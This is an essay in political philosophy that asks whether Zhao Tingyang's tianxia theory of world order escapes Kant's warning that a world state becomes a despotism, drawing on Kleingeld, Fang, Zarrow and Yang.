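# Whether tianxia escapes Kant's objection that a world state becomes a despotism

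## What is tianxia, and what did Kant warn against?

Tianxia (天下) is an ancient Chinese term that literally means "all under heaven". In *All under Heaven*, a review of the book of that name, the historian Peter Zarrow (2025) notes that the term appears on Zhou dynasty bronzes and in early classics such as the *Analects* of Confucius, and that English writers have often translated it simply as "empire", meaning China. Since 2000 the Beijing philosopher Zhao Tingyang has turned the term into a theory of world order. He argues that the world needs a political institution above its states, modelled on the order that the Zhou kings founded about 3,000 years ago.

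The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant addressed the same problem in his 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace*. He held that states ought in principle to live under a shared law. But he warned that a single power over the whole earth would turn into a "soulless despotism", and in practice he recommended a voluntary league. Zhao wants more than a league, so he has to explain why the power he proposes would not become a despotism.

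### Zhao Tingyang and his theory

Zhao is a professor at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy. Zhao (2020) recounts in *Alles unter dem Himmel*, the German edition of his main book, that a friend pressed him in 2000 to put his thoughts on tianxia into English. He wrote two papers, then translated them into Chinese and reworked them into *The Tianxia System*, which appeared in 2005, became a bestseller and set off a debate in China. He concedes that starting in English had drawbacks, because his English was limited and he had left out many classical texts that were hard to translate.

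Two journal papers brought the theory to readers outside China. *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven' (Tian-xia, 天下)* (Zhao, 2006) outlined it for English readers, and *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)* (Zhao, 2009) presented it in a new and improved form. Zhao's second, fuller book on the subject came out in Chinese in 2016, in German in 2020 and in English in 2021, as *All under Heaven: The Tianxia System for a Possible World Order*. Zhao says the arguments differ a good deal between the two books but the basic idea is the same.

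Zhao's vocabulary has changed, though, in a way that bears on Kant's objection. In 2006 he still used the word "empire" with approval, describing tianxia as the ideal of a perfect empire and comparing it with the Roman, British and American kinds, none of which he thought fit for the coming age. By 2009 he was treating empire as something to avoid, and wrote that a power could rule the whole planet and still fail to create a world. In the later book he treats the world as a political "subject", a starting point for political thought, and complains that imperial powers treat it as an object to subdue and exploit. A sceptic may suspect that only the label changed. Zhao can answer that even in 2006 he used "empire" to mean a world under a commonly agreed institution, and that he expressly ruled out a dictator or a superpower at its head.

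### Three meanings in one term

Zhao uses "tianxia" to mean three things at once: all the land under the sky, the shared assent of the earth's peoples (which he calls people's hearts, or minxin), and a world institution that keeps order for everyone. He insists that tianxia requires all three.

Zhao answers the charge of empire mainly by appealing to people's hearts. He quotes Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BC, who held that a ruler enjoys all under heaven by satisfying people with good government, and that land people are forced to give up does not count. By this definition, a conqueror who held every continent would possess only the land and would still not possess all under heaven.

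What counts as assent is less clear. In 2006 Zhao argued that it is better judged by carefully observing whether people follow a government of their own accord than by votes, because money, misleading media and tactical voting spoil elections. He also described, with evident sympathy, a traditional view that most people do not know what is best for them and that an elite which does know ought to decide sincerely on their behalf. Zhao's definition excludes a ruler whom people obey only from fear, but the observer who judges whether assent has lapsed may well work for the ruler.

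### The "non-world"

Zhao thinks humanity today has only one of the three things that make up tianxia, the earth. It has no institution that acts for the whole world and no order that all peoples accept, so he calls the present world a "non-world". He thinks a failed world is a more serious problem than the failed states politicians worry about, because no state can succeed in a failed world.

Zhao argues that order inside a state depends on order around it. He cites Lü Buwei, a minister of the state of Qin in the third century BC, who wrote that no state can be safe while the world is in disorder. But in his view, states pursue national interests, and an organisation whose members are states can only bargain between those interests. His main example is the United Nations. He credits it with reducing wars but not conflicts, and points out that it cannot resist a superpower. He calls it an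 agora without a polis, meaning a public square for debate with no city around it. In the 2006 paper, he describes the European Union as a company of nation-states that integrates one region and deepens that region's separation from the rest. On his account, neither body can consider problems from the standpoint of the world as a whole. He calls that standpoint "worldness" and contrasts it with "internationality", which is limited to relations between states.

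Much of this diagnosis is hard to dispute, and Zarrow, who remains sceptical of the theory as a whole, grants its strength. But he complains that Zhao says almost nothing about how to build the missing institution or what it would look like. The inference also has a weak point. The failings of the United Nations show the limits of an organisation without power over its members, but they do not show that an organisation with such power would be safe, which Kant doubted.

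### From the Zhou to the Qin

Zhao offers the Zhou dynasty, which he dates from 1046 to 256 BC, as evidence that people once put a version of tianxia into practice. By Zhao's account, the Zhou were a small tribe of fewer than 70,000 people who rebelled against a cruel king of the Shang, a people of more than a million. Victory left them leading about a thousand tribes, some much larger than their own, and they could not hold them by force. Their leaders, above all the Duke of Zhou, therefore designed what this report calls the Zhou system, in which a royal centre stood over many sub-states that ran their own internal affairs but owed duties to the centre.

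Zhao credits the Zhou system with centuries of peace. In his later book he calls it a regional experiment and admits that some of the texts he uses are later writings that tradition wrongly assigned to Zhou times. He keeps them because their stories entered the common imagination and had practical effects. That is a fair reason for a philosopher, but it makes the Zhou system weaker evidence of what institutions can do. Even in Zhao's account, as Zarrow summarises it, the system was in decline for the last five of its eight centuries.

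In 221 BC the ruler of Qin, having annexed the other states, founded a centralised empire and governed it through provinces instead of sub-states. Zhao wrote in 2006 that this reform left the ideal of tianxia unchanged and even seemed to widen it, since the Chinese could now think of all foreign countries as sub-states in theory. In 2009 he held that the empire had distorted the idea. In the later book, he says that the Qin destroyed the tianxia system but the concept survived.

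Two thousand years of imperial rule are evidence against the theory if the empire carried tianxia on, but not if it betrayed tianxia. Zarrow thinks Zhao tries to hold both views, because Zhao declares the system finished and then describes many institutions of the later dynasties in terms of tianxia.

### Kant's three options

Kant holds that states with no common law above them live in a state of nature, where war always threatens even when nobody is fighting. He discusses three arrangements that might replace it.

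A league of states is the most modest arrangement. Independent states join voluntarily to keep the peace, and nobody can force a member to obey. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (Kleingeld, 2004) describes Kant's model for the league as a congress where ministers submit their states' complaints to arbitration.

A world republic goes much further than a league, because states give up their lawless freedom and submit to common public laws backed by coercive power, much as individuals do when they form a state. On Kleingeld's reading, the members remain states within it, so she also calls it a "state of states". Kant held that reason requires a world republic, but he accepted the league as a substitute because states did not want to join anything stronger. He expected the league to hold back war, but with a constant danger of new outbreaks.

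A world state is a single supreme coercive power over all peoples, whatever its form of government. Kant calls it a "universal monarchy". Fang (2024) explains in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* that in eighteenth-century usage this phrase meant a supreme power entitled to intervene in the affairs of all states, whether or not a king held that power.

In a 1793 essay, Kant feared that a world commonwealth under one head might lead to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened more than once in states that grew too large. In 1795 he added that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that a soulless despotism, after destroying "the seed of good", finally decays into anarchy. He used "despotism" to mean rule in which the ruler's private will replaces public law and what everyone could agree to, so even a well-meaning ruler can be a despot.

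### The question and three answers

Zhao's institution is stronger than a league. The Zhou centre could refuse to recognise a sub-state's government and could send a punitive expedition against a sub-state that broke the common law. Zhao thinks the Zhou blueprint is too old to copy today. But Zarrow reports that in the later book Zhao still gives a "world sovereignty" authority over questions that affect all humanity, and limits state sovereignty accordingly. Zhao finds Kant's plan inadequate because it remains an arrangement among nations.

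Zhao relies on three safeguards to keep such a strong power from becoming the despotism Kant feared. The first is a layered order, in which the sub-states keep control of their internal life and the centre has only a limited advantage over them in land and arms. The second is the principle of no outside (wuwai), which forbids anyone to exclude a people from the order or treat it as a natural enemy. The third is relational rationality, a rule of choice that puts reducing mutual harm before maximising one's own gain. Zhao adds to this rule a standard he calls Confucian improvement, by which one party's condition improves if and only if the other's does.

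Zhao argues that tianxia escapes the objection. In *Tianxia*, an exchange with the French political philosopher Régis Debray, he writes that such an order would have no place for a king, because "the system itself is king". Debray suspects that it would be an empire under another name. He sees no way to achieve unity without some dominating force, and he asks who would nominate the judges of the world's supreme court and where the world government would have its capital. Zarrow partly agrees with Debray. He does not think Zhao is providing cover for Chinese expansion, but he judges that tianxia historically served to legitimate empire.

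Kant's objection may also not apply to an order that states form freely, if Kleingeld reads him correctly. She argues that he opposed one hegemon absorbing all states, and forcing unwilling states into a union, which would override their citizens' political self-rule. On her reading, his ideal remained a federation with coercive powers that states join willingly. Because Zhao insists on assent, tianxia might then escape the objection, provided that it really is a federation and that the assent is real.

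Fang disagrees. He thinks Kant worried about what a world state would become once established, however it was founded, and concludes that even a voluntary, republican one would be undesirable. If Fang is right, a tianxia that began with every people's consent would still need its safeguards against despotism to work.

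## Why did Kant think a world state would turn despotic?

Kant made his case against a world state in a few sentences spread across four works published between 1784 and 1797. The sentences are so brief that scholars still disagree about what he feared.

Kant's earlier warning, the 1793 remark about "the most fearful despotism", is tentative. He expected constant wars to drive states into a common constitution for the whole world, even against their will. He thought the same pressure must instead bring them into a federation, but only if this kind of universal peace proved still more dangerous to freedom. Fang stresses that "if" and takes Kant to mean that a world state need not become despotic, but is more likely to than an ordinary state and would be worse if it did.

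Kant's 1795 warning is firmer. He preferred separate states, even with the constant risk of war, to a world in which one power absorbs the rest, and one reason he gave was that laws weaken over distance. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he again argued that a world state would be too large to govern effectively. But Kleingeld points out that on the same page he wrote that law between states stays provisional until a universal union of states makes it definitive.

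So Kant kept the world republic as an ideal even while warning against a world state, and any account of the warning has to explain how he could do both.

### What Kant meant by despotism

In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant calls a government despotic if the ruler carries out laws that he has made himself, because he then treats the public will as his own. A despot in this sense need not be cruel. A government is republican if one body makes the laws and another carries them out. Kant separately classifies states by who holds supreme power, which may be a single person (autocracy), a nobility (aristocracy) or the whole people (democracy). He thought a monarchy could come close to republican government, and he mentions with some approval that Frederick II of Prussia at least called himself the first servant of the state.

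Kant held that democracy "in the strict sense" is always despotic, because everyone decides about, and if necessary against, a person who does not agree, so the "all" who rule are not really all. This argument is incomplete. Jonathan Bennett, who edited a modern English version of Kant's essay, remarks that Kant should have shown that a democracy puts legislative and executive power in the same hands, and that his emphasis on the outvoted individual hides this point, if he makes it at all.

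Fang thinks that when Kant called democracy despotic, he had in mind the ancient republics, where an assembly passed the laws and also decided particular cases. Such an assembly can change or drop a law whenever it becomes inconvenient, so nobody can rely on the laws. The charge doesn't apply to a democracy with a separate executive. Kant thought a despotic monarch had better prospects of reform than a despotic assembly. A monarch has to govern through other people, and on Fang's reading he needs published rules to direct them, which gives his will at least the form of public law.

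Two years later Kant seemed to reverse himself and called autocracy the most dangerous form of state for a people, because it leads so easily to despotism. Fang reconciles the texts by distinguishing two ways in which a private will can take over a state. In the first, there are no fixed public laws, so officials decide each case as they please. In the second, the laws are public and fixed but serve private interests, so not everyone could agree to them. An assembly that does everything itself has the first problem, while a lone lawgiver may have the second, even if others carry out his laws. This reading fits both texts, though another interpreter, Luigi Caranti, thinks Kant's attack of 1795 covers every kind of democracy. If Fang is right, a world government could have an excellent legal code and still be a despotism.

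In *Theory and Practice*, the 1793 essay that also contains the first warning, Kant gives examples of how to tell whether all could agree to a law. A people could never agree to a hereditary ruling class, so a law creating one is unjust. A war tax that falls on everyone in proportion is just, even if the taxpayers think the war unnecessary, but it is unjust if it spares some landowners and burdens others of the same class.

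A law can pass the test without a vote, even if the people would probably refuse their consent when asked. Kant leaves it to the legislator to apply the test, while the subjects must obey and may at most protest. If the legislator judges his own laws and nobody can compel him to judge honestly, the subjects' complaints are the main thing that might correct him.

### How distance weakens law

In his argument from size, Kant assumed that laws bind people only where someone can enforce them and that enforcement gets harder as territory grows. He concluded that a very large state would become a despotism and finally fall apart. He gave little historical support for this, since he did not name any of the overgrown states that he said had done so.

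It is also unclear why weak law should produce despotism rather than just a weak government. Kant does not explain this, but his definition of despotism suggests one answer. Laws restrain officials as well as subjects. If a governor's superiors cannot check what he does in a remote province, he can replace the law with his own will, which is despotism in Kant's sense. If people then stop obeying the governor too, nothing is left to hold the province together. Kant later defined anarchy as law and freedom without force, which fits this account only loosely, because his overgrown state has already lost its freedom by the time it collapses.

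This part of the argument holds up least well today, because a government can now send an order around the world in a second and watch whether its officials carry it out. Fang, who thinks Kant's worry about despotism should still be taken seriously, concedes that Kant's concern about effective government largely reflects his limited experience and that technology can solve the problem. But he argues that rulers have more motive and resources than ordinary people to exploit new technology, and will use it to tighten their control. If he is right, better technology weakens Kant's case for expecting anarchy much more than his case for expecting despotism.

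### The ruler who needs a master

A second argument comes from *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), where Kant described man as an animal that needs a master. People want laws that limit everyone's freedom, but each is tempted to exempt himself, so they need someone who can force them to obey a will that is valid for all. But this master can only be another human being, who has the same temptation and also needs a master. Electing a group of people to rule does not help, because each of them will abuse his freedom if nobody stands above him. Kant concluded that a complete solution is impossible, because nobody can build anything perfectly straight from the crooked wood that man is made of.

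In *Theory and Practice* he made this a legal argument. The head of state is the only person whom nobody may coerce. If someone else could coerce him, that person would be the real head of state, and the chain of command would go up forever. Adding a higher office therefore could not solve the problem. The second edition of *Perpetual Peace* adds that holding power inevitably corrupts the free judgement of reason, which is why Kant did not want philosophers to become kings.

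All this applies to a small duchy as much as to a world state, so it is not enough to show that a world state is worse. Kant did not think so in 1784. In the next section of the same essay, he called for a league of nations with a "united power" to enforce its laws. He saw some danger that humanity's vitality might "fall asleep" in such a condition, but accepted that danger for the sake of security.

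Kant changed his mind about coercion in the following decade, and by 1795 he was defending a league without coercive powers. Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, connects the changes in Kant's theory with the French Revolution. The new French republic spoke of liberating other peoples from their tyrants and forming an alliance with them, but most of those peoples did not regard the French invasion as a liberation.

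Kant's view of rulers therefore counts against a world state in particular only with the further premise that whatever keeps rulers tolerable in ordinary states would stop working on a global scale.

### A public too far away to judge

Fang finds that premise in Kant's account of public criticism. Kant hoped that even a despotic monarchy could gradually reform itself. He expected the reform to come from people openly discussing what their rulers do, not from the virtue of politicians or, Fang argues, from a good constitution alone.

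In *A response to the question What is Enlightenment*, Kant explained how a state could allow such discussion and still function. He distinguished two uses of reason, with labels that are nearly the reverse of modern ones. People make "private" use of their reason when they act in an official post, where they must obey and may not argue. The same people make "public" use of it when they write as scholars for a reading public. For example, a tax official would have to collect a tax he thinks unjust, but he could publish an essay against it.

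On Fang's account, this restrains rulers through their own foresight. A ruler who announces a plainly unjust law can expect everyone to resist it, so he has a reason not to announce it. But he can foresee resistance only if people have spoken up on similar matters before. The public must therefore be able to judge laws and have the courage to oppose them. In the 1793 essay, Kant called freedom of the pen "the sole palladium of the people's rights", meaning their only safeguard. He thought this could work without people being good, because love of honour and a proper understanding of their own interests would draw them into public debate.

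Fang argues that a world state would remove these motives. The government would be far away, and its laws would be so general that few people could see how they were affected. People who see no effect on their own lives, and who doubt that one voice among billions counts, will probably stop following the debate. A few intellectuals might go on criticising the government, but the ruler fears them only if they can rouse the general public, and by then the public has lost interest. Fang suggests that this loss of public spirit may be what Kant meant when he wrote that despotism destroys "the seed of good".

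Fang doubts that local politics could keep that spirit alive. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville thought people learned to care about public affairs by managing small matters in their own townships. But Fang argues that criticising a local council does little against an injustice that comes from the centre, and that in Kant's theory local governments have only the power the sovereign grants them.

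The evidence for this part of the argument is mixed. Fang cites a systematic review by Joshua McDonnell (2020), which found that people participate less in politics in larger communities. But the review compares municipalities, and its finding may not hold at the scale of a world state. Many people also follow national politics more closely than local politics, so distance cannot be the only factor.

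Kant's writings do not all support Fang either. In his essay on enlightenment, Kant has the scholar address the public as a member of a commonwealth or even of "cosmopolitan society", so he did not think public debate had to stop at a border. In 1795 he wrote that people everywhere now feel a violation of right in any one place. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas takes this as a sign that Kant would have welcomed a critical global public. Fang answers that such a public might help prevent wars among free states, but that restraining a supreme power would require a much stronger one. He also notes that Habermas conceded in the 1990s that no global public sphere yet existed.

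I think Fang's reply holds up, at least in part, because outrage differs from supervision. Millions of people may protest a massacre on another continent without ever reading a trade regulation. Kant made a similar point in his lectures on ethics, that a friend of all humanity spreads his affection so thinly that he loses his attachment to any particular person. A world government could respond to the occasional scandal and quietly change its basic rules in between.

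Kant also worried that a world state would have no outside rivals to keep its rulers careful, and that it would merge peoples whom differences of language and religion had kept apart.

### Conquest, or any world state at all?

How far these arguments apply depends on what Kant was warning against. Kleingeld argued in 2004, and again in her 2012 book *Kant and Cosmopolitanism*, that he was warning against forced unification. She starts by asking why Kant thought that individuals who live without a state may force one another into one, but that states may not force one another into a state of states.

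She answers that the two cases begin differently. Individuals without a state have no law to lose, so even a despotic state is an improvement for them. States already have laws. If they could compel one another to unite, the strongest state would set the terms and might destroy republican institutions that some others had already built.

Kleingeld, however, rests her case on citizens' right to decide for themselves, not on that risk. If bad consequences were the only objection, a group of just republics could rightfully annex a tyranny for its people's benefit. But people who want to be rid of a tyrant may still not want to join a particular federation on its terms. Kleingeld also expressly denies that Kant thought a state of states was more likely to be despotic than its members.

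This reading fits much of what Kant wrote. His 1795 warning describes one power outgrowing the others. The reading also explains how he could still call a world republic correct in theory. Kleingeld observes that Kant did not criticise the creation of the United States, though one would expect him to if he opposed every transfer of sovereignty to a higher level.

But Kant's stated reason for his warning was that laws weaken with distance, which suggests that force was not his whole objection. A union that every people joined gladly would cover the same territory as an empire that had conquered them all, so the reason applies to both. The 1793 warning also fits poorly with Kleingeld's reading, because there Kant worried about where a condition of universal peace might lead and did not mention conquest by one power.

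Fang also objects that a violent origin cannot be what makes a state despotic, because Kant accepted that most states began in violence and still expected them to improve. That seems right, but it weakens Kleingeld's argument less than Fang supposes. Kleingeld can still argue that a forced union wrongs people who were already governing themselves, even if it later stops being despotic.

According to Fang, Arthur Ripstein argues in *Kant and the Law of War* (2021) that Kant's warning about soulless despotism merely expresses his rejection of colonialism. Kant did detest colonialism, and elsewhere in *Perpetual Peace* he condemned European traders who treated inhabited lands as if nobody owned them and who brought soldiers into India on the pretext of setting up trading posts. But he objected there to the injustice done to the inhabitants, and did not mention the claim that laws weaken as territory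 grows. An overseas empire may be one case of what he feared, but it is hard to believe that he meant only that.

Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka (2008) argue that a world state is despotic because it tends to erase cultural differences and takes no account of the many peoples inside it. Fang objects that Kant used "people" in a political sense, for a group living under common laws, and never held that a state needs a single culture. Kleingeld agrees about the meaning of the word. Kant does mention cultural difference directly after his 1795 warning, but as something that stops states from merging, not as the reason a merged state would be despotic. He also contrasts the dead peace of despotism with a peace that rests on lively competition, so Byrd and Hruschka have identified something he valued, even if it was not his main argument.

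Ingeborg Maus (2006) thinks Kant's remarks on size concern only how large a territory a democracy can manage. She at least takes the size clause seriously, and Fang finds her explanation more plausible than Byrd and Hruschka's, but he objects that Kant did not regard democracy as the cure for despotism. A simpler difficulty is that Kant accepts in *Theory and Practice* that delegates may vote on the people's behalf in a large nation. He already had an answer to the problem that a whole people cannot meet in one place, yet he issued his warning in the same essay.

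Fang's own reading makes the best sense of the reason Kant gave, and it explains why a world state would be worse than an ordinary one. But it requires some reconstruction, because Kant did not mention public debate in either warning. He came closest to supporting it directly a few pages before the 1793 warning, where he praised freedom of the pen as the people's only safeguard.

A more serious problem is that Fang has Kant endorsing a world republic in theory but calling a world state undesirable in practice, even when it is voluntary and republican. Kant wrote the 1793 essay to attack the saying that something may be right in theory but useless in practice. One could defend Fang by distinguishing a single state, which Kant would reject, from a union whose members remain states, which he would keep as his ideal. But then Fang's conclusion would not apply to a real federation, and much of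 his disagreement with Kleingeld would disappear.

I think Kleingeld is right that Kant, in 1795, most directly condemned one state absorbing all the others, but Fang is right that Kant's reason also applies to states that unite peacefully. How badly a federation would suffer from the same weakness depends on how much it governs. If its centre only settled disputes between members, its members would still make most of the laws their people live under. But a federation whose centre could intervene in any member's affairs would be a universal monarchy, even if every member had joined freely.

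### Is the argument out of date?

Habermas and Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who works on global justice, both object that Kant relied on limited historical experience. The empires Kant knew sent messages by horse and ship. Kleingeld reports that in a 1995 essay Habermas also found Kant's position full of contradictions and argued that Kant's own principles should have led him to a federation with coercive powers. Habermas wanted to turn the United Nations into a cosmopolitan democracy with stronger enforcement powers.

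The charge succeeds against the claim that nobody could govern so large a territory, but not against the argument about human rulers, which does not depend on technology. It partly succeeds against the argument about public criticism. Easy communication lets people learn about distant decisions, but it does not make them care, and whether a world public could restrain a world government remains untested.

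In *The Law of Peoples*, the American philosopher John Rawls cited Kant's reasons for rejecting a world government and accepted his conclusion. Kleingeld complains that this let Rawls avoid discussing whether a world federation would be desirable. Her complaint seems fair on either interpretation of Kant. If Kant ultimately wanted a voluntary federation, Rawls was wrong to cite him against one. Even if Kant feared every world state, his reasons still need to be checked against conditions that have arisen since he wrote.

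### What a world order would have to show

Someone who proposes a world order and wants to answer Kant would have to show that:

- peoples join it freely and keep the institutions through which they govern themselves, and no single power absorbs the rest;
- its laws bind the centre's own officials, however far they are from the capital;
- those who carry out the laws cannot rewrite them, and the laws are ones that every people could agree to;
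- there is a remedy against rulers who abuse their power that does not depend on their goodwill;
- ordinary people far from the centre can find out what it does, care enough to object, and make their objections count;
- something else does the work of outside rivals in keeping rulers careful;
- the peoples inside it do not dissolve into one.

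## Is tianxia a world state in the sense Kant feared?

Zhao can quickly answer Kant's warning against a world state, because he denies that tianxia is a state at all. A reviewer in the *Asian Review of Books* sums up the attitude in a review of one of his shorter books: "The West had empires. China had tianxia." If Zhao is right, Kant's warning does not apply to tianxia.

Kant used "universal monarchy" to mean a kind of power, which an institution can hold under any name. Whether tianxia is a world state in the sense he feared therefore depends on what its centre is allowed to do.

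### The powers of the centre

Zhao set out these powers most fully in his 2009 paper. Zhao (2008), in *A Political Philosophy of World*, had already given much the same list in rougher English. In the Zhou system as he describes it, the centre:

- takes charge of universal laws and institutions and keeps order in the world;
- judges disputes between sub-states;
- controls shared resources such as great rivers, lakes and important minerals;
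- examines the political legitimacy of each sub-state and decides whether to recognise it;
- supervises social and political conditions inside the sub-states;
- leads punitive expeditions against a sub-state that breaks the universal law.

The sub-states contribute to the common wealth in proportion to their production and natural resources, and they help with disasters and water control. Otherwise they run their own economies and keep their own customs and values. Zhao calls them independent in almost every form of life "except their political legitimacy and obligations".

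The centre leaves a sub-state's economic policy alone, but it judges whether the sub-state's government has any right to govern, which is a large exception to the sub-state's autonomy. If a government adopts a policy that the centre dislikes, the centre can open an inquiry into the government's legitimacy without forbidding the policy, and the government knows that an army can enforce the result. Zhao's list doesn't specify the grounds on which the centre may refuse recognition, so nothing in it prevents this.

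Fang uses the historian Franz Bosbach's definition of universal monarchy, which covers intervention by regulation and by force, both within states and between them. The Zhou centre fits this definition closely. It regulates relations between sub-states by making common laws, settling disputes and controlling the rivers. It intervenes in their internal affairs by supervising them or withholding recognition, and it can send expeditions to impose its will by force.

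Zhao says that the Zhou design is too old for today's world, so he could disown any item on the list. But he asks for the same kind of power for the present. He blames the failure to end international conflict on the absence of "a supreme political authority". He also complains that the United Nations has "no substantial power", so he presumably wants the institution he proposes to have it.

Zhao also builds his order from the top down. He follows the ancient philosopher Mozi, who wanted to divide the world into sub-states and smaller units because he thought it too big for its highest government to manage alone. Like Mozi, Zhao distrusts unions, because states with conflicting interests do not become peaceful just by uniting. In the federation that Kleingeld finds in Kant, by contrast, the states exist first and decide to unite. Zhao also wants the world, its states and its families to follow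 one consistent way of governing, as "different manifestations of one universal institution". That leaves peoples less room to keep their own political institutions than his description of independent sub-states suggests.

### Tianxia and guo

The argument that tianxia is not a world state starts from language. Classical Chinese has one word for the world as a political whole, tianxia, and another for a state, guo (國). As Zarrow explains, Zhao concludes from this that tianxia in no sense refers to a state, unlike the Greek polis. Zhao also cites Laozi's saying that one should view a family from the viewpoint of the family, a state from that of the state, and tianxia from that of tianxia. He takes this to mean that world politics is a separate level, with problems that nobody can see properly from the viewpoint of a state.

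The seventeenth-century scholar Gu Yanwu, whom Zhao cites, treated tianxia much more like a civilisation than a government. He distinguished its fall from the fall of a state, in which one dynasty replaces another and which the emperor and his men are responsible for preventing. Tianxia falls when humanity and righteousness fail so badly that people eat each other, and everyone is responsible for preventing that.

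Some recent scholars also interpret tianxia in ways that don't involve a world state. Matsudaira writes in *Tianxia, or another Grossraum?* that in the Chinese classics the term refers to the ideal relationships between states. In *Tianxia: Between Cosmopolitanism and Nationalism*, Yong Li (2025) interprets the Confucian idea as a "statist cosmopolitanism", which aims at global peace and development but gives priority to states and does not treat them as mere instruments.

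These readings are reasonable, but they don't help Zhao much. A civilisation or a set of good relationships has no army and recognises no governments, whereas Zhao says there is no tianxia without a world institution. He also puts the world before the state, which reverses Li's order of priority.

Zhao's own history of the concept raises a further difficulty. The legal scholar Xu Bijun quotes him in *Is Zhao's Tianxia System Misunderstood?* (2013) as saying that tianxia was a political concept under the Shang and the Zhou, and became a pure symbol of morality only from the Qin onwards. Gu wrote some eighteen centuries after the Qin, so his contrast between a dynasty and a civilisation belongs to the moral phase and is little evidence about the Zhou system, which was a government.

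Zarrow doubts that tianxia was ever separate from the state in political life. He writes that a tianxia was always defined by the state that claimed to be one, though not every state was a tianxia. Emperors liked to quote a line in Mencius, a Confucian classic, saying that heaven does not have two suns and the people do not have two kings.

The political theorist Yang Shang-ju (2017), in *Schmitt's Thought Offers a Criticism against the Universal Empire?*, makes a simpler objection. Zhao avoids the word "state" and calls tianxia a "world institution" or a "complete political unit". But he also says that it is the highest political unit, and sovereignty means supreme power. Yang asks what such a government could be if it is neither a world government nor a world state, and finds no clear answer in Zhao. The objection seems decisive for Kant's purposes, since he worried about supreme power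 in any form.

### Does the later Zhao want a weaker centre?

Zhao increasingly describes tianxia as a network, which sounds much less like a state. He already called the Zhou system an "open network" in 2009, but he said it consisted of a world government and its sub-states. According to Zarrow, *All under Heaven* describes the Zhou order as a web of ruling clans that largely governed themselves, although the Zhou king still had ultimate authority.

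In *Tianxia System for a Future World and Peace in the Future*, an interview with a Russian journal, Zhao (2024) says that his theory dismantled the hierarchy and single command of the ancient concept and turned the world into a system of boundless networks with no single centre. If we take this literally, Kant's objection does not apply, because nobody holds supreme power.

It is hard to take it literally, though. Zhao says he made this change in his 2005 book, but four years later he still regretted the lack of a supreme authority. Yang also quotes a passage from the 2011 edition of the same book, in which Zhao argues that every political unit needs a higher one to guarantee its order, unless it is itself the highest. Zhao is therefore arguing for a highest unit, and Kant's point about the head of state applies to that unit because nobody stands above it to restrain it.

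In the same interview Zhao says that tianxia would have to wait for advances in artificial intelligence and for efficient sources of energy such as controlled fusion. It would also need something like a single currency, a uniform world tax rate and substantial changes in states' political systems. He takes the idea of a world tax from the French economist Thomas Piketty, but thinks Piketty's proposed rate is too high.

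A network could do some of this. States can agree on tax rules by treaty, and the countries of the euro area share a currency without sharing a government. But those countries had to create a central bank that none of them may instruct, and Zhao has always held that bargaining between states cannot produce a world order. Someone would have to set the rate of a world tax and deal with any state that refused to collect it.

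Zhao adds that tianxia is a "shared system" rather than a community. He thinks a community needs common beliefs and values, while a shared system only needs its members to be compatible, so it can include many cultures and religions. But removing the need for common beliefs doesn't limit what the authorities could make people do.

On paper, Zhao's modern centre has fewer powers than the Zhou centre. In the book he keeps national sovereignty and limits world sovereignty to questions that affect all humanity. In the interview he doesn't mention the recognition of governments or punitive expeditions, though he doesn't renounce them either. A common currency and tax rate would also extend the centre's power into economic life, which the Zhou centre mostly left to the sub-states.

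The book's limit is also less firm than it looks. Climate change plainly affects all humanity, but one country's energy policy, birth rate or laboratory research may too. If the centre decides which questions affect all humanity, it sets the boundary of its own authority.

### Attraction instead of conquest

Zhao's other main defence is that tianxia grows because people want to join it. In Yang's summary, peoples with other cultures enter Zhao's world order voluntarily, through a process closer to conversion than to conquest. In *All under Heaven*, Zhao argues that China formed like a whirlpool around the Central Plain, which drew in the surrounding peoples partly through the "spiritual attraction of Han culture".

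Zarrow reports that Zhao also explains the whirlpool by competition for power and by how easy it was to wage war on and occupy the land. On this account, the whirlpool drew in armies as well as admirers. Zarrow points out that the Koreans and Vietnamese had close contacts with China and still worked hard to keep their borders. He also asks whether the Dzungars, a people of Inner Asia whom the Qing dynasty conquered, ever accepted that the dynasty stood for tianxia.

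Zhao could admit all this and still insist that a future tianxia must grow by attraction alone. He argues in the interview that domination is no longer a good strategy for survival, because states can now do one another so much harm that a hegemon may destroy itself. That gives powerful states a reason to avoid conquest, but it does not show that other states will join freely.

If Kleingeld is right that Kant was condemning forced unification, joining freely would matter a great deal. But on her account, consent matters because it protects citizens' self-government. If a people joined tianxia by referendum and the centre refused ten years later to recognise the government that people had elected, the people would have lost the self-government its consent was meant to protect. A voluntary tianxia would therefore satisfy Kleingeld only if the centre gave up its power over the legitimacy of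 governments or was bound by strict rules in using it.

On Fang's reading, the free formation of a world order does little to answer Kant's objection, because the danger lies in how an established power behaves. Most citizens of a lasting world order would have been born into it and would never have agreed to it.

Attraction may also turn into pressure as the order grows. The first members join because they like the terms. Once most of the world shares a currency and a court, the last few states may join because staying out would harm them too much, even if Zhao would allow it. They would still join without a war, but their joining would no longer show whether they approved of the order.

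### Who decides?

Yang's main charge is that tianxia is essentially a universal empire. Following the German political scientist Herfried Münkler, he describes two routes to perpetual peace in European thought. One relies on treaties between sovereign states, and Kant's league is the best-known example. The other puts a single government above all states to judge their disputes. Its main representative was the medieval poet Dante, who thought separate rulers would always come into conflict without a universal monarch above them. Yang argues that Zhao's theory follows this second route but expresses it in Chinese vocabulary.

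Zhao had noticed tianxia's resemblance to Dante's empire. He replied that Dante thought the Romans superior to other peoples and wanted the empire to have God as its spiritual guide, whereas a truly universal institution cannot favour any ideology. That difference is real, but it concerns who may rule and in whose name, and both orders still have a judge above all the others.

Yang uses "empire" for any single government above states, whatever its constitution, and he explicitly includes Kant's world republic. Kant thought the world republic was right in theory. So even if Yang is correct to call tianxia an empire, it doesn't follow that Kant would have condemned it.

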